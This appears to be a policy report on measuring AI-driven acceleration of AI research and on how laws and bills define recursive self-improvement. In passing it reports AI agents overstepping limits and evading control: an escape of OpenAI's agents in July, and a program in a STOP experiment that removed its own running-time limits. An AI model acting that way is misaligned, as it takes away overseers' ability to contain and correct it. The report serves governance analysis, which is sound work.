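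Measured output is harder to exaggerate than a feeling of being faster, but it still has to be converted into an estimate of research progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day. He calculated that if each line was as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and the assumption about quality is a large one. In a separate study summarised in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that passed the automatic tests.

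Anthropic has also measured the share of the work that Claude leads, which was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and this share doesn't measure speed. Suppose that 26% of the work used to take 26% of the time, and that Claude now does it instantly while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job would then take 74% of the old time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The real effect could be larger if Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller if people spend the saved time checking its work.

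### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the speed-up so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund METR.

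The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could include unreleased models, although it did not ask to try them. Including them matters because a model can help build its successor for months before the company releases it, if the company releases it at all.

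Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if it has a clear goal and someone can grade the result. The team would not have been surprised if the speed-up were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR fitted one line to the scores from before October 2025 and another to the scores from after it. The second line was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally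 well.

The estimate is so sensitive because the index has no natural unit. If one model improves from 50% to 60% on a test, and a later one improves from 85% to 95%, the scores alone don't show which was the bigger advance. That depends on how much harder the last few tasks are, which is partly a guess.

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration, but was less confident about what had caused it. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

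Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of this. Brinsa reports that METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public figures could therefore make a weaker or stronger case for a doubling than the full evidence does. A government inspector with legal powers would be better placed than the public to check, although even METR's researchers were uncertain how to interpret what they saw.

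A doubling may seem hard to square with staff who say they work 12 times as fast. Cotra shows how the two figures could fit together:

1. Capabilities grow partly through more computing power and partly through better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
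2. Better methods need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the work must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after several months at the faster pace the speed-up has to be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

Each step depends on assumptions that nobody has tested well, and Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain. But the argument is still useful to anyone drafting a threshold. A law that applied when AI doubled the speed of "research" would take effect much earlier if that meant how fast researchers work than if it meant how fast their models improve.

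### Twice as fast as what?

When METR included models from every developer, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible reasons. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation for Anthropic's doubling in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, had found that the best score across the industry began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This was around when reasoning models arrived, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nostalgebraist thinks the 2024 jump was mostly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic got the same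 boost from the same technique about a year later. On this reading, each company roughly doubled its pace once, and coding agents may have had little to do with either jump.

This is a serious alternative, because nobody credited the earlier acceleration to AI agents, which weren't good enough at the time. The alternative also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's conclusion that AI explained most of the speed-up by October 2026, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for that conclusion.

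The choice of baseline also affects whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. The company wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, since METR found progress about twice as fast and attributed most of the change to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone amounts to a speed-up of 1.7 times. That falls short if the policy requires AI alone to account for a doubling, but Anthropic has crossed the threshold if AI only has to be a plausible main cause of one. If the "fastest sustained rate" is the one OpenAI reached in 2024, Anthropic may still be well below twice that rate.

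A lab's statements about its own progress can also be hard to reconcile. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and it credited an above-trend score for Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

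Both statements can be true. As ideas become harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. Comparing Google's progress with its past would then show no speed-up, even though a comparison with an identical lab without AI, which nobody has, might show a large one. Anthropic has used both comparisons. Its policy refers to a past rate, but according to a report on the trading platform Webull, the company considered in its August risk report whether research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

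Some evidence also suggests that test scores overstate how well AI does ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as projected from test scores, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The projected tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam concludes that real research is much messier than the tests. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on tests alone, although AI can speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks.

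### OpenAI's pretraining record

Tests also become less useful as models approach full marks. Anthropic's August report stated that its most concrete evaluations had begun to "saturate". METR has the same problem. The full title of its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

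Pretraining loss may remain useful for longer, because there is nearly always some room to improve it. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so a model that gives the correct next token a high probability has a low loss. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

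OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to use the measure to limit the pace of AI development. Under his proposal, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits.

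The most obvious problem with using loss as a measure is that it ignores reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. If a law limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. They could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more useful during that time.

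Companies also split text into tokens differently and would test on different samples, so their scores would be hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of even OpenAI's own curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop.

Even if the drop in loss is real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of mostly human research at once, and then used computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. Loss would then fall quickly for a while even if AI agents had contributed nothing. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

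### When improvement feeds on itself

A large speed-up can still fade. For Good's feedback loop to take off, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner. Economists describe this condition with a number, *r*, which is how many times software capability doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Doubling capability can mean halving the computing power needed for the same performance.

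This calculation assumes that AI does all the research, so that research effort rises in proportion to capability, and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. Capability doubles when the total research done so far grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but the AI systems doing it are twice as productive, so it takes only 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and 1.19 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

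The table gives the length of each doubling in months if the first one takes a year.

| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 24.0 |

Capability keeps growing in all three cases, but growth speeds up only if *r* is above 1. With *r* at 1.2, the simple model leads to infinite capability in about nine years, so it cannot hold forever. Some limit would end the acceleration before then, though possibly only after enormous gains.

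Eth and Davidson (2025) use essentially this model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. In image recognition, for example, the computing power that the best programs needed to run halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. If total research effort had doubled every 18 months over those years (an invented figure), *r* would be 18 divided by 15, or 1.2. Looking at several areas of computing, they find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1.

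They do not claim to have settled the question. A follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*. If *r* is 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and the loop soon stalls. If *r* is 3.6, each doubling takes about 0.6 times as long as the last, and five doublings take little more than two years.

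The historical data also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. If researchers made progress mainly because they could run bigger experiments, the data overstate what AI could achieve with fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, extra research work could largely replace computing power. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, adding more of either helped little without more of the other. Eth and Davidson see ways around limited computing power, such as making experiments more efficient, but accept that it would slow progress.

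A more recent model does little to reduce the uncertainty. In July, METR (2026) published a note on a paper that two of its researchers had written with seven other economists. METR avoids the term "recursive self-improvement" because people define it so differently, and looks at the strength of the feedback instead. It identifies the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. The paper suggests parameter values, which METR calls "very loose" and a first draft. Shortages of data, computing power or experiments could each cause an acceleration to die out. METR did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

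### Could a regulator tell in time?

After a first doubling of twelve months, the second takes 10.7 months if *r* is 1.2 and 14.3 months if it is 0.8, a difference of about a third in the rate of progress. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, so the highest was 2.6 times the lowest. With errors of that size, a regulator could not reliably distinguish the two values of *r* until the fifth doubling, when progress would be about three times as fast with the higher value. By then, if *r* was 1.2, capability would have grown 32-fold in about four years, or in about one year if the first doubling had taken three months.

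Better measurements would shorten the wait. But the regulator would also have to rule out other causes of acceleration, because progress can speed up for a while with *r* below 1 if a company buys more chips, hires more people or discovers something like reinforcement learning for reasoning. To estimate *r*, the regulator would need to measure research effort as well as gains in capability. Measuring effort requires records of the computing power spent on experiments, staff numbers and the work done by agents. Most of this information is confidential, although the July paper lists data that companies could usefully release.

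Experts' forecasts would not have given much warning either. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who are known for predicting rapid progress, put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at less than 4%. They now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. METR's report was their biggest reason for the change, so if the trend break turns out to be a late gain from reasoning models, that forecast will probably be too early.

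The published record also lags behind events. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

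METR published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months later. An inspector with a permanent right to see the internal figures could have raised the question in July. But she could have judged only the current pace, since the data could not have shown whether it would last. A rule that took effect when the pace doubled would sometimes restrict a company whose speed-up was about to fade. That may be acceptable if the restriction is mild, such as a duty to report more often, because waiting for proof that the improvement was compounding could take several doublings.

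## What do current laws and bills define?

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already regulate the developers of the largest AI models, but neither law defines AI self-improvement. Their coverage depends largely on how much computing went into training a model. Newer bills in Congress and the California legislature specifically address self-improvement, but their sponsors describe it differently. Depending on the wording, a bill could cover every frontier model now on sale or none of them.

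### Thresholds for training compute

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 calculations (1 followed by 26 zeros). The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 calculations. It presumes that a general-purpose model whose training took more than that poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market.

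Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens, and then by six. The K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion weights was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.9 × 10^23 calculations. That is about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 calculations and exceed both thresholds.

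A developer can work this out from its own training records, so both thresholds are fairly clear. The EU's is less firm because a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. SB 53 adds a test of company size. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, companies must comply if they make $500 million or more a year, and the law is aimed at models that could kill or injure 50 or more people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

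Neither threshold depends on whether people or AI did the work. If people designed one model and AI agents designed another, and each took 2 × 10^26 calculations to train, their developers would have the same duties. Absolute Zero, which learned from problems it set itself, had only 7 billion weights and would fall far below both thresholds. Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, add nothing to the count of training calculations because they do no training.

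The two laws also differ in which computing they count. California includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The EU's recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, also include the computing used to generate synthetic data. Suppose training a model takes 8 × 10^24 calculations, and an older model used another 4 × 10^24 to write its training examples. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU threshold only because it includes the older model's calculations. The recitals also mention models "training other models" as a possible source of systemic risk, but the threshold does not depend on whether a model does this.

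SB 53 comes closest to regulating self-improvement in its rules on internal use. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its frontier models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments of this risk to the California Office of Emergency Services. These duties apply when a model helps to build its successor, so the law covers that work without defining it. But the developer assesses the risk itself, and the law does not require it to state how much of its research is done by AI.

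Other states have followed California. New York built on SB 53 with its RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois passed the first US law requiring third-party safety auditors in 2026, according to Capitol Releases. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

### When a modified model counts as new

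A self-improvement loop may never produce a model that looks new, since each cycle can change the previous version only slightly. The European Commission addressed part of this problem in its July 2025 guidelines. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^24 calculations to train, the threshold is 10^24.

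This rule works for large-scale retraining, but it misses changes that take little compute. The weight edit that Fan and colleagues reported took a few hours on one GPU. A modern GPU can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second, or about 10^19 in three hours. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose from around 10^23 calculations, and a third of that is more than 3,000 times what the edit could have used.

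By contrast, the guidelines treat anything the original developer does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's life. A company whose model graded its own work and retrained on the results every night for a year would still have one model at the end, so an inspector watching for new models would not find any. Later versions of a systemic-risk model are still regulated, because its developer must keep assessing it throughout its life.

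SB 53 uses a vaguer test. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and the law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". The test could cover an edit that takes little compute but has a large effect, if the developer or a court decided that the edit was substantial. However, the report is due only on release, and a company might use a modified version internally for months before that.

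### The EU's research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. On a plain reading, this exempts internal testing and much of what people mean by self-improvement. A company could train a model, have it run experiments for six months, and use the results to build a successor. If the company never sold the first model, it could call all of that model's work research.

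One can reasonably argue for a narrower reading. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be well before release. So if a model eventually reaches European customers, the Act probably covers some of what happened before release.

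"Putting into service" can also include a company's own use of an AI system in the EU for its intended purpose. A coding agent that staff in Paris rely on every day may therefore no longer qualify as a research project. This would do little to regulate an agent working in a Californian data centre.

The exemption matters most for models that stay inside the company, which may be the ones that contribute most to building their successors. A law that applies only when a model is sold may take effect after the model has already helped build the next one.

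### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to regulate much earlier than that. They announced their bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September, the date of *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the press release announcing the bill, notes that Meta and OpenAI promised to stop development if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors argue that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour its commitment. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and the sponsors cite the escape of OpenAI's agents in July as evidence that companies are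 losing control.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a low threshold, since most writers use the word for systems far beyond human ability. The September press release had described systems that "surpass" human intelligence. A model about as good as a competent professional at most office work might meet the summary's definition but not the press release's.

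In a November article for Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen points out that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The bill instead covers self-improvement through its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, the first of which is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, and deployment includes use inside a company.

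The word "capacity" makes this a test of what a system can do, regardless of how its owner uses it. A hospital that keeps a copy of an open-weight model to summarise patients' notes would possess a banned system if the model was also good enough at AI research, and the hospital might have no way of knowing.

The phrase "greatly accelerate" raises the measurement problem again, because the words Schlangen quotes give no baseline. He thinks it is debatable whether the doubling that METR found at Anthropic would qualify. But he notes that "automate" has no adverb like "greatly", so a prosecutor would not need to show that the automation made much difference. The sponsors have also said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier companies have already developed.

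A developer could reply that a model automates "the process" of research only if it can do all of it, which would exclude agents that can write code and run experiments but rarely come up with a good new technique. This argument is plausible, but the sponsors' statement about today's models counts against it, and an executive who relied on it would take a large risk. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means that a court dissolves the company.

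Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, a person is generally reckless if she knows about a serious risk and ignores it. An engineer could be reckless if she suspected that her company's next model might have one of the six traits and kept training it.

The sponsors might not mind that the definition covers today's frontier models, since they want to pause advanced AI development anyway. But the pause would end once the agency had rules and a review process, while the ban would still apply to companies whose products already had the banned capability. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but skill at AI research would be difficult to remove because it comes largely from skill at coding and mathematics, which customers pay for.

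The superintelligence bill attaches prison terms to a "could lead to" test, which resembles the weaker test in the July 2026 pathogen policy. Under that policy, work that "could potentially result" in a dangerous outcome needs only a review.

In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be a priority for the new Congress, perhaps with some Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. That bill does not define RSI, but a bill about RSI alone would need to.

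### Khanna's ban with an approval process

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, shared a summary of his planned Human Control Over AI Act with CNBC in September. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve until federal guardrails existed and a new agency approved the activity case by case. It would also ban models from independently changing their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls.

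The part about containment and shutdown is the easiest to apply. An inspector can find out whether an agent altered the software that confines it, as long as the agent could not also alter the logs. The program in the STOP experiment that removed its own limits on running time would be a fairly clear case. The part about core objectives is harder to apply, because although a developer may write an agent's goal into its prompt, a model's tendencies are spread through its weights, and nobody can read them there and compare them with those of an earlier version. Ordinary reinforcement learning could shift them without anyone noticing.

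In the summary, the first part apparently depends mostly on the phrase "recursively self-improve". The definition's exact boundary might not matter very much, because the agency would license both training and deployment. A developer would need permission for a large training run whether or not it counted as self-improvement. The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Naming companies draws a very clear line, but Congress would have to revisit the names whenever a new competitor caught up.

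Khanna would also place independent auditors inside every frontier lab, who would report directly to the agency. This would partly solve the problem of developers classifying their own work. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. These offences are specific acts, so engineers could tell what to avoid more easily than under the Sanders and Casar bill.

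Khanna said he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and wanted it to "give voice to the AI safety community".

### A bill that measures

In August 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would not ban anything. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Its signatories included chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, according to Whitesides's office. The statement asked the government for help building the means to slow down, rather than for a slowdown itself.

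The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. CAISI would also have to test this ability directly when it evaluated a frontier model before release, and it could ask developers for their internal figures.

This avoids most of the problems with the two bans. CAISI would not need to decide whether a system had crossed into self-improvement, because the bill attaches no penalty to the answer. If Anthropic reported that 40% of its development work went ahead without human review and Google reported 10%, the evaluators could ask what each had counted, since the bill lets them request the method as well as the estimate. After a year or two, Congress would have much better figures for setting a threshold.

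The weakness is that the government's power to ask for figures comes through its testing agreements with companies. Whitesides described it as applying "when frontier labs partner with federal evaluators", so a company without such an agreement would apparently not have to report anything. The published description also gives CAISI no way to act on an alarming answer. That may be why the bill has a Republican co-sponsor, but it also means the government could watch a dangerous acceleration in some detail without the power to stop it.

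### Newsom's recommendations: a cap or a ban?

California may act sooner than Congress. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, two years after vetoing a tougher law (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November.

Newsom's AI safety recommendations would require independent safety testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes it as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input".

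That is close to Anthropic's strict sense of the term, so a cap with this wording might not restrict anyone at first. A developer might also easily avoid it by having a person choose between two designs an AI had prepared and calling the choice human input.

It is also unclear how a regulator would cap recursive self-improvement if it is defined this way. A model either designs its successor without human input or it doesn't, so it is hard to see what amount a cap would limit. The governor's announcement described a power to *cap* recursive self-improvement, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report for including a *ban*, which would be equivalent to a cap of zero.

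Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and has promised to move quickly on legislation.

### Becker's limit on computing power

State senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December. It is the only one of these bills to set a quantity that a company could measure. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that companies use for recursive self-improvement and require them to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

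Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, is a sponsor of the bill. He sees it as a way to address the problems that led to his November lawsuit against OpenAI over the July escape and related incidents.

A cap on a share of computing power is harder to check than a speed limit because the result depends on which computing counts. Suppose the cap is 20%, and a company uses half its computing to serve customers, 25% to train its next model, 10% for experiments that agents design, 5% to run those agents, and the rest for other work.

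| What counts as self-improvement | Share of computing | Effect of a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents that do research | 5% | None |
| The agents and their experiments | 15% | None |
| The agents, their experiments and training the next model | 40% | The company must halve this work or expand elsewhere |

Focal News describes RSI in this bill as AI systems building "more capable successors". That could support the last row, since the training run produces the successor, but a company would prefer the first row.

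A cap on a *share* also allows more as the company grows. If the company in the example has a million chips, 400,000 of them do the work in the last row. It could comply by adding a million chips to serve customers, while keeping all 400,000 on self-improvement. A developer could dilute the data quota in much the same way. An absolute limit would prevent this, but it would favour companies that were small when the law passed.

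A limit on computing also doesn't limit what each chip can achieve. When AI finds a more efficient way to train, the same share of computing produces a more capable model. The quarterly review is a sensible response to this and to the moving baseline that makes AI so hard to regulate, because an agency can change a limit much faster than a legislature can. The agency would need good information to do so, and the bill would require monthly reports on how companies divide their computing between safety work and advancing capabilities, with independent evaluators to verify them.

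The waiting period may prove more useful than the cap. An inspector could check it by comparing the date staff first had access to a model with the date the model began to help train another. The wait would also limit how fast a loop could run. If each generation depended on the one before, a 60-day wait would limit a developer to at most about six generations a year, however capable its models became.

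The law would still need a test for a "new" model. Starting the waiting period for every saved version would make ordinary reinforcement learning impossible. If the period started only when a developer gave a model a new name, the developer could keep the old name and go on changing the weights. A court would also have to decide whether a model "trains" another by writing the code for its training run. If writing that code did not count as training, most of what AI now contributes to frontier development could continue during the waiting period.

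It is not yet clear when the limits would apply. The first Focal News article describes them as standing requirements. The following day, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reported that the emergency office could intervene only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay the internal use of new models, or require companies to devote a percentage of their computing to reducing risk.

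With standing limits, the state would not have to prove that AI was speeding up research. If the limits required such a finding first, the emergency office would face the same uncertainty METR did at Anthropic, and developers would probably challenge the finding in court.

Becker said the bill would cover the five labs "moving fastest" but did not name them. If the law measured speed by improvement in capabilities, a company might avoid coverage by holding back a release or its test results. Ranking companies by the computing power they own would be cruder but harder to manipulate.

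### McNerney's pause

Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement technology. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Another of McNerney's measures would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. His earlier law, SB 813, set up a framework for independent safety assessments (Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

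A pause needs a more precise definition than a reporting duty, because a company has to know what to stop doing. "Recursive self-improvement technology" could mean an agent that runs experiments, the software that lets it start training runs, or any model good enough at coding to help. According to Focal News, both senators' bills target AI that can improve itself "without human intervention". Under that wording, a developer might be able to keep working during the pause by having a person approve each step. The evaluators in McNerney's other measure could help if they had the authority to decide that such approval was a formality.

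Both senators' bills are early in the legislative process, and their wording may change. The table compares the measures based on their texts, their sponsors' descriptions and press reports as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Trigger | Who is covered | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Training above 10^26 calculations | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue of $500 million or more | The developer; the attorney general enforces | Published safety plans, incident reports and summaries of internal risk; civil penalties |
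| EU AI Act (in force) | Training above 10^25 calculations, or designation | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | European Commission | Risk assessment and notification; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or any one of six precursor traits | Any person or entity | New federal agency; courts | Ban; up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
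| Human Control Over AI Act | Recursive self-improvement, or a model changing its own objectives or controls | Frontier labs, with four named | New federal agency | Ban until the agency approves; criminal penalties for disabling safeguards |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | None; tracks AI's ability to develop later models | Developers with federal testing agreements | CAISI | Testing and requests for internal figures |
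| Newsom's recommendations | A model able to design its successor without human input | AI developers | State of California | Power to cap; emergency shutdown |
| Becker's bill | Share of computing spent on self-improvement; internal use of a new model | The five labs "moving fastest" | Office of Emergency Services, each quarter | Cap, waiting period and monthly reports |
| McNerney's bills | Development of recursive self-improvement technology | AI developers | Legislature sets the pause; outside evaluators oversee development | Temporary pause; continuous human oversight |

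## Should the line be bright or risk-based?

Lawmakers can regulate AI self-improvement with a bright line that an inspector can check or with a test based on risk. Becker's cap on a share of computing power comes close to a bright line. Sanders and Casar's ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence depends on a judgement of risk. Legal scholars have debated this choice for decades, usually as "rules" versus "standards", which roughly mean bright lines and risk-based tests.

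### When it pays to settle the details in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to use, because people have to guess what an official will decide and the official then has to decide it.

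Whether a precise rule is worth writing therefore depends partly on how often people will use it. Suppose it costs $3 million more to write than a vague standard and saves $20,000 in legal advice and argument each time someone applies it. The rule pays for itself after 150 uses. If it applies to large training runs, and five developers each start six a year, reaching 150 takes five years, and by then the rule would probably be out of date. If it applies to code changes, a single company might reach 150 in a morning. This favours precise rules for routine work and case-by-case judgement for the few decisions that matter most.

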